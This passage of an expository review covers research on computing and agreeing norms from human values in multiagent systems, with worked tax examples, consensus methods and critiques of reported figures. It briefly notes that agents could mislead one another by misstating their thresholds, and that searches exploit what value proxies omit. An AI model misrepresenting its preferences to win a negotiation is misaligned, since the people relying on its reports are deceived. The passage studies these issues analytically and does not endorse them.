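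The formula also leaves out how agents respond. An obligation to clean up litter scores the same whether everyone obeys it, everyone ignores it, or agents take another route to avoid the litter. Adding up the scores of separate norms also doesn't account for their combined effects. At the junction, "give way to the left" and "give way to the right" each promote safety, but together they stop both cars. The selection method would avoid this only if someone had marked the two norms as exclusive.

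There is still a good case for judging some norms by what they command, because certain values concern how people treat one another more than any later result. Serramia and colleagues give the example of wearing dark clothes at a funeral, which promotes respect. It is hard to say what further outcome a regulator would measure. Likewise, requiring a form only from foreigners might catch as many smugglers as requiring it from everyone and still be unfair. Anyone who reads the norm can see the unfairness, but measuring safety would not reveal it.

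Measuring outcomes also requires a model of the agents and a formula for the value, and either can be wrong. In their 2021 tax example, Montes and Sierra score only the final state of the society, so norms that achieved equality cruelly would score as well as norms that achieved it gently. No regulator could build a reliable simulation for each of 1,411 proposals.

A norm's content is therefore good evidence of whether it supports values such as respect and equal treatment, but weak evidence of how it affects safety or the distribution of wealth, which depend on what people do once the norm is in force. A regulator could use the selection method to cut a long list of norms to a few sound norm systems, then simulate or pilot those whose benefits are only predicted.

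## Values as measurable goals from which norms are computed, from 2019

A regulator who wants to judge norms by their outcomes must measure how well an outcome serves a value. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) supplied the formal basis for this, in work first presented in 2019. Montes and Sierra then used it to build a program that searches for the norms that score best. Earlier work on values took its candidate norms, and their support for each value, from a list drawn up by hand.

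### Equality in four formulas

Sierra and colleagues treat a value as a preference between states of the world. The function Prf(s, s′) gives the strength of a person's preference for state s′ over state s, on a scale from −1 to 1. Norms matter because they change the outcomes of actions. For example, under a 20% income tax, a worker's money grows on payday by 80% of the salary instead of the full amount.

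The alignment of a norm with a value is then the average preference over all the steps the world can take under that norm:

alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step of every path) / (number of steps)

A path is a sequence of steps, each from one state to the next. There are usually too many paths to list, so a program samples some at random.

One value can have several formulas. Sierra and colleagues show this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. They compared no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. The players' gains in each round are:

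| Choices | No tax | Flat tax | Incremental tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 0 and 9 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 4 |
| Both defect | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 |

They then defined four readings of "equality". The strictest considers only the relative gap between the players' accumulated gains, and the loosest considers only a player's own gain. In the simulations, players chose at random from the available actions. When one player always made the same choice, the incremental tax did best under the strictest reading. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because it shrinks both players' gains in proportion and leaves the relative gap unchanged. Under the two intermediate readings, the three norms mostly did about equally well. Under the loosest reading, no tax ranked first and the incremental tax last for a player who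 always cooperated.

The incremental tax also removes the reason to cooperate, because under it two players who cooperate earn no more than two who defect. The strict reading does not take this into account, and players who chose at random could not respond to it.

### From a formula to a set of norms

The method of Montes and Sierra has five steps:

1. The designer lists the variables that describe the state of the system.
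2. The designer writes norms with adjustable parameters, such as "pay x% of your wealth in tax", and sets limits on each parameter.
3. The designer grounds each value as a goal and writes the goal as a semantics function, f_v. This gives every state a score from −1 (strongly opposes the value) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (strongly promotes it).
4. A program fills in the parameters, simulates the system many times under the resulting norms, and averages the scores of the final states.
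5. A search algorithm changes the parameters and repeats the fourth step, looking for the highest average.

In symbols, the alignment of a normative system N with a value v is

Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(out(P^N))]

where P^N is a random path that the system can take under N, out gives the last state of the path, and E is the average over paths.

The search works on parametric norms. Their parameters can be non-numeric, such as a yes-or-no condition on whether a television viewer is under age. The designer still decides what the norms are about, and the search only sets their parameters. For example, it could find the best fine for illegal parking, but it could not introduce a different kind of measure, such as building a car park.

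### A society that pays taxes

Montes and Sierra tried the method on a simulated society of 200 agents, each of which starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100. At every step the program ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five equal groups. Agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the agents receive it back. Ten of the agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying. Four norms govern each step:

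- The tax norm sets a rate for each fifth of the population.
- The redistribution norm sets the share of the fund that goes to each fifth. The shares must add up to 100%.
- The detection norm sets the probability of catching an evader, up to a limit of 50%.
- The fine norm sets what a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

The designer wants to promote two values, equality and fairness. Equality is 1 − 2 × (Gini index), which is 1 when everyone has the same wealth. Fairness means that evaders should end up poor, and is measured as 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest fifth) − 1. If the agents kept their starting wealth, the Gini index would be about a third and about a fifth of the evaders would be in the poorest fifth. The formulas then give 0.33 for equality and −0.6 for fairness, close to the 0.34 and −0.59 that Montes and Sierra measured.

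They also wanted norms that serve both values, so they defined a combined score. It is the product of the two values' scores, with a minus sign if both are negative.

The search uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random settings of the 12 parameters and scores each by simulating 500 paths of ten steps. It then draws random pairs of settings, keeps the better of each pair as a parent, and mixes the parameters of two parents to produce new settings. The best five settings of each generation carry over unchanged to the next. Montes and Sierra chose this method because it does not require the slope of the score, which is hard to calculate when the score comes from simulations.

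The search produced these norms. Rates and shares run from the poorest fifth to the richest:

| | For equality | For fairness | For both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 |
| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Extra fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
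| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

An alignment of 0.95 with equality means the Gini index fell from about 0.33 to 0.025. The equality norms tax all groups at similar rates and share the fund fairly evenly, so the rich pay more than they get back.

The fairness norms have about the same chance of detection and fine as the equality norms, or lower. But they take about 70% of the wealth of the top two groups, where undetected evaders end up, and give the largest share of the fund to the middle group, which consists mostly of agents who pay. Hardly any money enters or leaves the poorest group, so an evader who has fallen into it stays there.

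Montes and Sierra call these norms optimal, but the search stops as soon as a setting scores above 0.9. The settings it found for equality and fairness are therefore good, though better ones may exist.

### Serving one value at the expense of another

Norms that serve one value may neglect another. To measure this, Montes and Sierra scored each set of norms on the values it was not designed for. They call two values compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the norms score at least d on both. They also ran the search again to find the norms with the highest such d:

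| Norms | Equality | Fairness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting wealth) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| For equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| For fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| For both combined | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| For greatest compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The fairness norms also reduce inequality, because they move wealth from the top groups to the middle. But the equality norms do much less for fairness: under them, only about 36% of the evaders end up in the poorest fifth.

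The first two rows show a fault in the combined score. The equality norms score higher than no norms on both values, yet their combined score is lower. This happens because the formula multiplies the two scores, so when fairness is negative and equality is positive, any further gain in equality lowers the combined score. The search still found norms that score well on both values, but the fault could mislead a search in a system where one value is hard to bring above zero.

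The last two rows are rival compromises. The compatibility norms score 0.03 higher on equality than the norms for both combined, but 0.14 lower on fairness. Montes and Sierra concede that one could see this as little improvement. The comparison also depends on how the designer has scaled the formulas. If equality were 1 − Gini instead of 1 − 2 × Gini, the norms for both combined would score about 0.86 on equality and 0.88 on fairness, and the compatibility norms 0.87 and 0.74. The norms for both combined would then be the more compatible, even though the society had not changed. Equal scores of 0.74 therefore show that the two values are equally well served only if the designer has a reason to treat the two scales as equivalent.

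### Dividing the credit among the norms

A designer may also want to know which of the four norms is responsible for a good score. Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. The term is unrelated to moral values. A program calculates it by adding the norms one at a time, recording how much each one raises the alignment, and averaging each norm's contribution over every possible order.

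For example, suppose a society scores 0 with neither detection nor fines, 0.2 with detection alone, 0 with fines alone, and 0.6 with both. Detection adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Fines add 0 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to the total gain of 0.6.

For a norm n in a normative system N, the general formula is

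φ(n) = Σ [ |N′|! × (|N| − |N′| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ Algn(N′ with n) − Algn(N′) ]

The sum covers every set N′ of the other norms, and |N| is the number of norms in N. With four norms, there are eight such sets. A society cannot lack a tax rate, so removing a norm means resetting it to a baseline under which nobody's wealth changes. The baseline has no taxes, no detection, no fines, and equal shares of the fund for all five groups.

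| Norm | For equality | For fairness | For both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Gain over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

Montes and Sierra prove that the Shapley values must add up to the gain over the baseline. The Shapley values add up correctly for equality and for fairness. For the combination, the paper reports a sum of 0.88, but the four printed values add up to 0.83. Rounding could explain a difference of only about 0.02, so at least one of the printed figures is probably wrong.

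In the equality results, the Gini index falls because each agent receives a similar amount back after paying tax. Taxing everyone at similar rates barely changes the index, just as the flat tax left the gap in the prisoner's dilemma unchanged. Montes and Sierra nevertheless conclude that only the tax rates matter and that the other three norms contribute almost nothing. Their analysis misses the effect of redistribution because the baseline already divides the fund equally, so "removing" the redistribution norm leaves redistribution in place. With a baseline that returned each group's own taxes to it, the analysis would have attributed much of the fall to redistribution.

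The zero for tax rates in the last column could also mislead. Montes and Sierra show that a norm with a Shapley value of zero is irrelevant only if adding a norm never lowers the score. They checked this condition by brute force and found that it held for the equality norms but not for the other two sets. The tax rates may therefore help in some combinations of norms and do harm in others, with the effects cancelling out.

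### What the formulas missed

Norms that scored high on equality or fairness still produced results that few people would call equal or fair. Under the equality norms, most evaders ended up as the richest agents in the society. The equality formula measures only the spread of wealth, which ten rich evaders among 200 agents hardly affect. Under the fairness norms, the evaders ended up at the bottom, but most of the agents who had paid their taxes also ended up in the lower half of the wealth range. The fairness formula depends only on the evaders' position.

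Both formulas are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for a value, and a search will exploit whatever a proxy omits. The taxi that waited until evening so that it could speed also exploited a loophole, but here the authority's own program finds it. The designer can repair a formula, for instance by subtracting points when honest agents lose wealth, but someone has to look at the outcome first because the score doesn't reveal these problems. In the tax society, plots of the final wealth with the evaders marked made both problems visible. In a system with thousands of variables, a designer might not know what to plot.

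Montes and Sierra make the designer responsible for defining what a value means, but hope that later work will derive semantics functions automatically. That would require a more general account of what values are. In 2024, Osman and d'Inverno wrote in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* that nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of values, and they offered one based on research in social psychology.

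### Agents that cannot respond

In the tax society, evaders always try to evade and the others always comply, whatever the tax rate or the fine. Montes and Sierra chose this to keep the example simple, and their method allows agents that reason about norms. But the choice limits how the results can be interpreted. Fines usually work by deterring people, but here they only take money from evaders who are caught. A tax of 79% on the second-poorest fifth, as in the norms for both values combined, does not make anyone work less or start evading. Detection is also free, so nothing in the search favours a low detection rate. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to change with the mix of agents and the way they reason.

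Sierra and colleagues average preferences over every step, but the result often does not reflect how the society reached its final state. Under their strict reading of equality, the preference for a step is the old gap minus the new one. In the sum of these differences along a path, every gap cancels except the first and the last. For paths of equal length from the same start, the average therefore ranks norms exactly as a score of the final state would. To account for hardship along the way, the designer has to score each state the society passes through and then take the average or the worst score. Montes and Sierra mention this as an alternative.

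Scale is a further difficulty. Each generation of the genetic algorithm needs up to 50,000 simulations (100 settings with 500 paths each), so a full search of 500 generations would need up to 25 million. That is feasible for 200 agents who make no decisions, but it would be much harder for agents who plan. Montes and Sierra leave open how the amount of computation grows with the size of the system.

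Montes and colleagues later addressed some of these limits with a language that can express a wide range of rules, not just parameters. A program turns the rules into a game and uses game theory to predict how likely each outcome is. The designer then scores the outcomes against the values. In this version, agents can respond to the rules, provided they behave as game theory predicts.

### Five objectives and a vote

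Multiplying two scores or taking the lower one forces the designer to choose a trade-off before the search begins. Riad and colleagues postpone this choice. Their model, NOVA, treats each value as a separate objective and looks for the Pareto front, the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one value without doing worse on another. The agents then vote on which of these solutions to adopt.

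They used the same tax society, first with equality and fairness and then with five objectives. In the second version, equality is the government's objective and fairness is the middle fifth's. The richest fifth wants as large a share of total wealth as possible, the second-richest wants to gain as much as possible from the common fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. The second-poorest fifth has no objective. The last three objectives are closer to group interests than to values in Schwartz's sense, because people in other groups would not judge an outcome by them.

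Riad and colleagues compared four evolutionary algorithms, running each 30 times. Their main measure, hypervolume, is larger when the solutions on the front are better and more varied:

| Algorithm | Two objectives | Five objectives |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.322 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.343 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.386 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 0.378 |

The first three were statistically tied on two objectives, where MOMBI2 failed almost completely, but on five objectives MOMBI2 tied for first with MOEA/DD. The norms a regulator gets may therefore depend on the search algorithm as well as the values.

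With two objectives, the agents chose norms that scored 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness. Riad and colleagues report this as an improvement on the single-value norms of Montes and Sierra. A closer comparison is with the norms that Montes and Sierra found for both values combined, which scored 0.71 on equality and 0.88 on fairness. Neither set of norms scores higher on both values.

The printed parameters make any comparison doubtful. The shares of the fund in the chosen solution add up to 276%, although the paper requires 100%. They may be relative weights that the program rescales, but the paper does not mention rescaling. The chance of catching an evader is 92%, although the paper, following Montes and Sierra, limits it to 50%. A government that catches nearly every evader can do more for fairness than one that catches at most half. In the solution with five objectives, the shares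 add up to 372% and the chance of catching an evader is 96%.

The vote also fails to reflect the groups' objectives, because each agent picks one of the norms at random and votes for the solution that gives the highest value of that norm for its own group. Taken literally, this rule means that an agent that picks the tax norm votes for the highest tax on itself. In the chosen solution with five objectives, the poorest fifth pays 71% in tax and the other groups pay between 12% and 44%, although the poorest group wanted only a low tax rate.

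The Pareto front is more useful than the vote because it shows how far values conflict. In an earlier version of the work, when Riad and colleagues gave priority to the richest group's share, it rose to 99.9% of all wealth and equality fell to −0.60. Giving priority to fairness left equality close to its best, but norms with excellent equality scores varied widely in fairness. This agrees with the lopsided relation in the tax society of Montes and Sierra. But fairness scores in the earlier version reach 7, and the formula cannot give more than 1, so only the general pattern should be given any weight.

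### Policies on poverty in Barcelona

Unlike the tax society, the model in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Aguilera, Montes and colleagues, 2024) represents a real place. It simulates people in four districts of Barcelona, using the city's demographic data and charities' figures on people without an address, to test whether policies that discriminate against the poor increase inequality. The philosopher Adela Cortina calls such discrimination aporophobia.

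Their agents decide for themselves what to do, at least after five in the afternoon. Before that, employed agents have to work, and at night everyone has to sleep. Each agent has needs such as food, shelter and friendship, adapted from Maslow's hierarchy, and the satisfaction of each need decays over time. The agent chooses the action with the highest score:

score = sum over needs of (expected satisfaction × urgency × importance)

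The urgency of a need is one minus its current satisfaction. If an agent's need for food is only 20% satisfied, that need has an urgency of 0.8, and the agent will probably go to buy groceries. If it cannot afford them, it gets none.

Aguilera and colleagues wrote six actual or proposed policies as norms, and charities helped them label each one as discriminatory or not. Six norms can be switched on or off in 64 combinations, so the researchers could try them all and needed no search algorithm. They ran each combination ten times with 100 agents, for a simulated four months. Each norm on its own had the following effect on the Gini index of wealth:

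| Norm | Discriminatory? | Change in the Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unemployment benefit of 700 a month | No | Fell |
| 2. Minimum income of 735 a month for people with no money | No | Rose about 3.5% |
| 3. Housing for homeless people | No | Rose about 3.5% |
| 4. Fine of 500 for sleeping on the street or a minor crime | Yes | Rose about 3.5% |
| 5. Prison for those who cannot pay the fine | Yes | Rose 18.3% |
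| 6. Eviction of people who have run out of money | Yes | Rose 4.7% |

Together, the three non-discriminatory norms lowered the index by 18.8%, to 0.405, and the three discriminatory ones raised it by 20.8%. The share of agents with no money left was about 24% without norms, 7% under the non-discriminatory norms and 39% under the discriminatory ones. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that discriminatory policies are associated with greater inequality.

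The norms' separate effects support a narrower conclusion, that most of the difference seems to come from the unemployment benefit and prison for unpaid fines. Applied alone, the fine and two of the three non-discriminatory norms each raised the index by about 0.02. That is no more than the standard deviation in the paper's highest and lowest results, so these increases may be noise. The highest index, 0.600, came from combining the three discriminatory norms with the minimum income and housing. In this model, whether a policy pays money to many people matters more than whether it is labelled discriminatory. The benefits are also unfunded, since none of the six norms raises money for them.

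The housing norm shows again how a proxy can fail to measure the value it stands for. With the norm in force, none of the agents who had run out of money were homeless, and the model classed them as unemployed instead. But the Gini index, which measures only wealth, rose. A regulator who judged the policy by this index would reject it, although it had housed the homeless as intended.

Aguilera and colleagues assume that every agent knows and obeys the norms and that enforcement is perfect. Their model lets agents change their daily behaviour as their needs and money change, which makes it a better test of policy than one in which each agent always pays or always evades. But it has not been checked against what happened when Barcelona adopted any of these policies, so the reliability of its predictions is unknown.

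The study does not adjust the size of a benefit or a fine. IIIA-CSIC, the Barcelona research institute behind much of this work, lists finding the best levels for such parameters as the third stage of the project, which also covers Johannesburg and New York. Such a search would favour the levels that score highest on its formula, so the choice of measure will matter more than it did when the researchers could look through all 64 combinations. Aguilera and colleagues plan to measure homelessness, evictions and education as well, and a formula that included homelessness would count the housing norm's effect on it.

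## Agents that judge and negotiate their own norms, from 2023

In the tax society and the Barcelona model, researchers wrote the formulas for the values and compared the norms, and the simulated agents had no say in the rules. In 2023 Montes and colleagues proposed giving agents part of this work. A human still chooses each agent's values and the goals that give those values meaning, but the agents predict what a proposed norm would lead to, score that outcome against their goals, and agree on which norms to adopt.

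Each agent uses the same goals to judge actions, outcomes and norms. If economic equality is below the threshold set by an agent's goal, the agent might give money away, and might also support a new tax. Norms use rewards and punishments to make some events more likely than others, so an agent judging a norm has to predict how others will respond to those incentives.

The paper suggests that agents could reach agreement by voting, argument or negotiation, without choosing among them, and acknowledges that the resulting norms may conflict with some members' values. It is a self-described "blue sky paper" with no experiment, so it gives no evidence that agents can agree on good norms in this way.

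### Two agents and a tax

Suppose a society has a Gini index of 0.4, and each candidate norm taxes everyone's wealth at a single rate and shares the proceeds equally. This shrinks every wealth gap by the same proportion, so a tax rate of t lowers the index to 0.4 × (1 − t). Equality is one minus the index, and agent A's threshold for it is 0.7, while agent B's is 0.3.

If the agents value only equality, they have no conflict, because B accepts any tax rate and they can adopt one that satisfies A. They can disagree only if they have a second value, so suppose both also value autonomy, measured as the share of wealth people keep after the tax. A wants this share to be at least 0.5, and B wants at least 0.8.

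| Tax rate | Gini index | Equality | Autonomy | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Rejects | Accepts |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.80 | Rejects | Accepts |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Accepts | Rejects |

No tax rate satisfies both agents. A vote between the two ends in a tie, and in a larger society the more common type would win. Argument would help if they disagreed about the tax's effects, but they agree. In a negotiation, A could accept 20% by giving up 0.02 of equality, or B could accept 25% by giving up 0.05 of autonomy. A's concession looks smaller, but this assumes that a point of equality is worth as much as a point of autonomy.

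An agent that knows the other's goals can find such offers more quickly. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes a method by Montes, Osman and Sierra that uses theory of mind, the ability to represent what others think and want. With it, an agent can judge a norm from another agent's perspective as well as its own. B could then work out that A will reject a tax of zero but is close to accepting 20%. If B assumed that A shared B's thresholds, it would wrongly expect A to accept a tax of zero. The method also gives agents a reason to mislead one another, since A might get a higher tax by pretending to have a higher threshold.

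### Who decides what a value means

Montes and colleagues want humans to have complete control over the meaning of values. But in an open system the agents have different makers, who may ground the same value differently. Osman and d'Inverno's 2024 framework makes these differences visible. It arranges values in a taxonomy, a tree in which general concepts branch into more specific ones. The leaves are properties that a program can measure. The tree also records each value's importance and how the values are related.

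Fairness, for example, might branch into balanced give-and-take and an equal workload. Suppose three neighbours each give four hours of help, but one of them receives ten hours and the other two receive one hour each. The workload is equal, but the give-and-take is unbalanced. Two agents that disagree about whether this arrangement is fair can compare their trees to find the property behind the disagreement, though they still have to decide which property should count.

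Programs can also learn the meaning of a value from people. Osman reports a project with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona on the four basic principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. Doctors read patient cases that describe an action and its effect on the patient, then label the principles that the action promotes or demotes. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the formulas that best fit these labels. The formulas will describe how doctors understand the principles. Patients might label the cases differently for autonomy, so whoever chooses the labellers has much of the control that a designer has when writing a formula by hand.

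### One value system for everyone

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe three steps for finding a society's values: identify the values that matter in a setting, estimate each person's value system, and combine the results. For the third step, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, had already offered a method called ℓp-regression. If member i gives a value the weight xᵢ and has influence wᵢ, the method looks for the collective weight x that minimises

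Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x|^p

The exponent p determines how much large disagreements count. Suppose five agents with equal influence give equality weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. With p = 1, the consensus is the median, 0.3, which is close to most of the agents' weights. With p = 2, it is the mean, 0.38. As p approaches infinity, only the largest disagreement matters, and the consensus becomes the midpoint between the extremes, 0.55. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the p = 1 case utilitarian and the infinite case egalitarian, because the infinite case minimises the largest distance between any agent and the consensus.

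They applied the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, with religion and permissiveness as the two values. The table shows their results on adoption by homosexual couples. Its last column combines the ratings and weights using Serramia and colleagues' method for scoring norms.

| Method | Weight of religion | Rating by religion | Rating by permissiveness | Score for permitting adoption |
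|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, countries equal | 0.504 | −0.288 | −0.054 | −0.17 |
| p = 1, countries weighted by population | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.11 |
| p = ∞, either weighting | 0.580 | −0.158 | −0.077 | −0.12 |

A regulator using the same survey answers would permit adoption under the second method and prohibit it under the other two. Choosing p and each country's influence is therefore a political decision.

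Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude from the first row that Europe slightly prefers religion when countries count equally. But because the number of countries is even, any weight between the two middle ones, Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51, minimises the sum. A consensus of 0.49, a slight preference for permissiveness, would have been just as good.

A high p protects the agents with the most extreme views rather than minorities in general. The 0.58 in the last row is the midpoint between the Czech Republic, at 0.22, and Georgia, at 0.94. The other 32 countries have no effect on it, and neither would a minority with moderate views. Agents can also gain influence by exaggerating. If the agent at 0.9 in the example claimed 1.0, the consensus would move from 0.55 to 0.6, whereas the median would stay at 0.3.

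### Several agreements instead of one

A single consensus may represent nobody well, so in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let agents form groups, each with its own agreement. Every agent has a limit on how far it will concede. It repeatedly adjusts its position towards those of the agents it is linked to, but also back towards its original view, and it drops a link when the other agent's position is too far away. Agents that remain linked form a group.

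The pull is stronger for values the agent cares about more. Moving a rating by d gives the agent a penalty of (d / (1 − weight))², so a change of one point has a penalty of 6.25 if the value's weight is 0.6, but only about 2 if it is 0.3. As a result, agreements end up closer to the ratings of the members who care most.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 people who had taken part in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. With the strictest of four limits, the method produced 45 groups, many of them containing one person. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. Of the eight groups, one ranked becoming a supplier of sustainable energy to the whole country as its first choice, and another ranked it last. Smaller groups reached agreements closer to their members' own views.

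The experiment gave everyone the same limit on how far they would concede, which the researchers calculated from the distances between participants instead of asking them. The limits also protect members less than they seem to, because the program compares agents' current positions and does not check how far each has moved from its original view. Suppose five agents rate a policy 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, care about it equally, and have a limit of 1.5. Each is close enough to its neighbours to keep its links, so all five can end up at 3. The outer two will then have moved by 2, which is more than their limit.

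Separate agreements help when different groups can follow different norms. The researchers suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas. But everyone at a junction has to follow the same rule, so the groups would still need to bargain with one another, and the smaller ones could still lose.

### Values learned from behaviour

People find it hard to state their values as numbers, so a program could try to infer them instead. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do this in two steps. First, a neural network learns what each value means from pairs of action sequences. Each pair has a number for how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. Then inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, finds the weights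 on those values that best explain an agent's choices.

They tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters balance professionalism, or following good practice, against saving lives above all else. In the other, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments adapted from Shanghai and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned each value's meaning from 10,000 comparisons for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers. The learned meanings correctly ordered at least 98.7% of test pairs for the firefighters and all of them for the drivers.

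The program recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002, but it was less successful with the drivers:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

The learned weights produced the same routes as the true weights and predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between random pairs of routes. Roads that save time usually save fuel too, so the driver's choices do not reveal which of the two matters to the driver.

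This error does little harm if the program only has to predict routes, but it matters when the program chooses norms, because a norm can break the usual correlation between values. Suppose a lower speed limit would reduce the driver's fuel cost by 4 units and add 1 unit of travel time, with no effect on comfort. The driver would lose 0.67 by the true weights but gain 4 × 0.148 − 0.447 = 0.145 by the learned weights. An agent using the learned weights would therefore vote for a limit that the driver opposes.

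The test conditions were also favourable. The simulated agents chose by a weighted sum of values, and the program had exact comparisons and the agents' full decision rules instead of a sample of their trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone understands each value in the same way, and acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in a multicultural society.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to whole societies. Their algorithm learns one meaning for each value, sorts agents into groups with similar priorities, and learns how an agent with each group's priorities should behave. They tried it on 15 simulated firefighters with five value systems, and on 28 simulated car drivers with 14:

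| | Groups found | Agents' preferences predicted | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 4 or 5 | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Car drivers | 4 to 6 | 90.8% | 89.0% |

The learned behaviour was usually close to the best possible, but for the firefighters only 47.1% of the groups' policies were on the Pareto front.

An average can hide poor predictions for a minority. The drivers' 90.8% could mean that the program predicts everyone about equally well, or that it scores 95% for 26 drivers and 36% for the other two, which is worse than guessing. Before using learned values to choose norms, an operator should check the worst-predicted agents as well as the average. If people have always been able to satisfy two values together, the operator should also ask them directly about any norm that would satisfy one but not the other. It is safer to use learned values to find norms to propose than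 to use them in place of people's consent.

### Obeying a norm and endorsing it

Agents may also follow a norm without endorsing it. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, separate the two in an architecture that treats norms as constraints and values as objectives. An agent looks for the allowed action that best promotes its values. It follows the collective norms if its behaviour fits them, and endorses them if they are compatible with its values.

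Their test of endorsement uses thresholds much like those of Montes and colleagues. An obligation is strongly acceptable to an agent if the required action meets the agent's minimum on every value, strongly unacceptable if it meets none, and weakly acceptable otherwise. In the tax example, A strongly accepts a rate of 25%, while B accepts it only weakly because it doesn't meet B's minimum on autonomy. B may still pay the tax, so an operator who saw only the payments could not tell the two agents apart. But B is more likely to evade the tax if monitoring stops, or to vote for its repeal.

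The test does not depend on the size of a shortfall or the importance of the value. A 50% tax is also weakly acceptable to B, although it leaves autonomy at 0.5 instead of 0.75.

Their test of following has a different weakness, because it compares the agent's own rules with the collective ones and ignores what the agent does. A driver who considers 60 km/h acceptable but always keeps to a limit of 50 for fear of a fine counts as finding the limit "weakly unacceptable", despite complying with it. Sileno and Zurek present the definitions as a sketch and report no experiment. They warn that majority decisions tend to suppress minority voices. They suggest requiring the collective to hear those harmed by a norm and to protect them where necessary, but leave the formal rules for this to future work.

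### An equilibrium between values and norms

Montes and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which values legitimise the norms in force and those norms promote the values. One can call the loop an equilibrium when the norms' outcomes give members no agreed reason to change the norms. This differs from a Nash equilibrium, since B might find that evading the tax does not pay and still want to abolish the tax.

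The tax example has a range of such equilibria. Suppose that changing the rate requires both agents' consent, and that an agent consents to any change that leaves its thresholds met or brings it closer to them. At 0%, A wants a higher rate, and B has no objection until the rate reaches 20%. At 50%, B wants a lower rate, and A has no objection until it falls to 25%. Between 20% and 25%, any change that helps one agent moves the other further from its threshold, so every rate in that range is stable, and the final rate depends on the starting rate.

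The agents therefore still need a way to choose among the stable rates. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) examines a related problem in games, where a norm can select one equilibrium from several. Agents may all want to cooperate but use different criteria of fairness to choose. For example, A might propose the stable rate that maximises equality, and B the one that maximises autonomy. The paper suggests that agents should be somewhat flexible about which norms they follow, since otherwise they may fail to reach an agreement that both would prefer to none.

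The members' values can change as well. Sileno and Zurek point out that someone who joins a community usually learns its norms first and only later the values they are meant to promote. If B grew used to a tax of 25% and its autonomy threshold fell from 0.8 to 0.75, both agents would be satisfied, even though the tax had not changed. Osman describes a deliberate use of this process, in which simulations help new firefighters bring their values closer to their department's. That may be desirable in a fire service, but the same process would make an unjust norm look legitimate in a society that has to live with it.

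## Norms written and followed by language models, from 2024

Most earlier software agents could not use a norm written as a sentence, such as "no smoking indoors", so a designer had to translate each norm into a precondition, a formula or a numerical parameter. An agent that runs on a language model can read such sentences and write new ones. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) argue that this spares designers from encoding norms by hand and lets agents reason about norms outside the simplified settings that suit formal logic.

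Norms written in natural language lack an exact definition of a violation. Two agents with different models may disagree about whether a customer in a café was "quiet", because the answer depends on how each model interprets the word. By contrast, the sequence of states determines whether a car entered a junction before another car left.

### Agents that persuade one another

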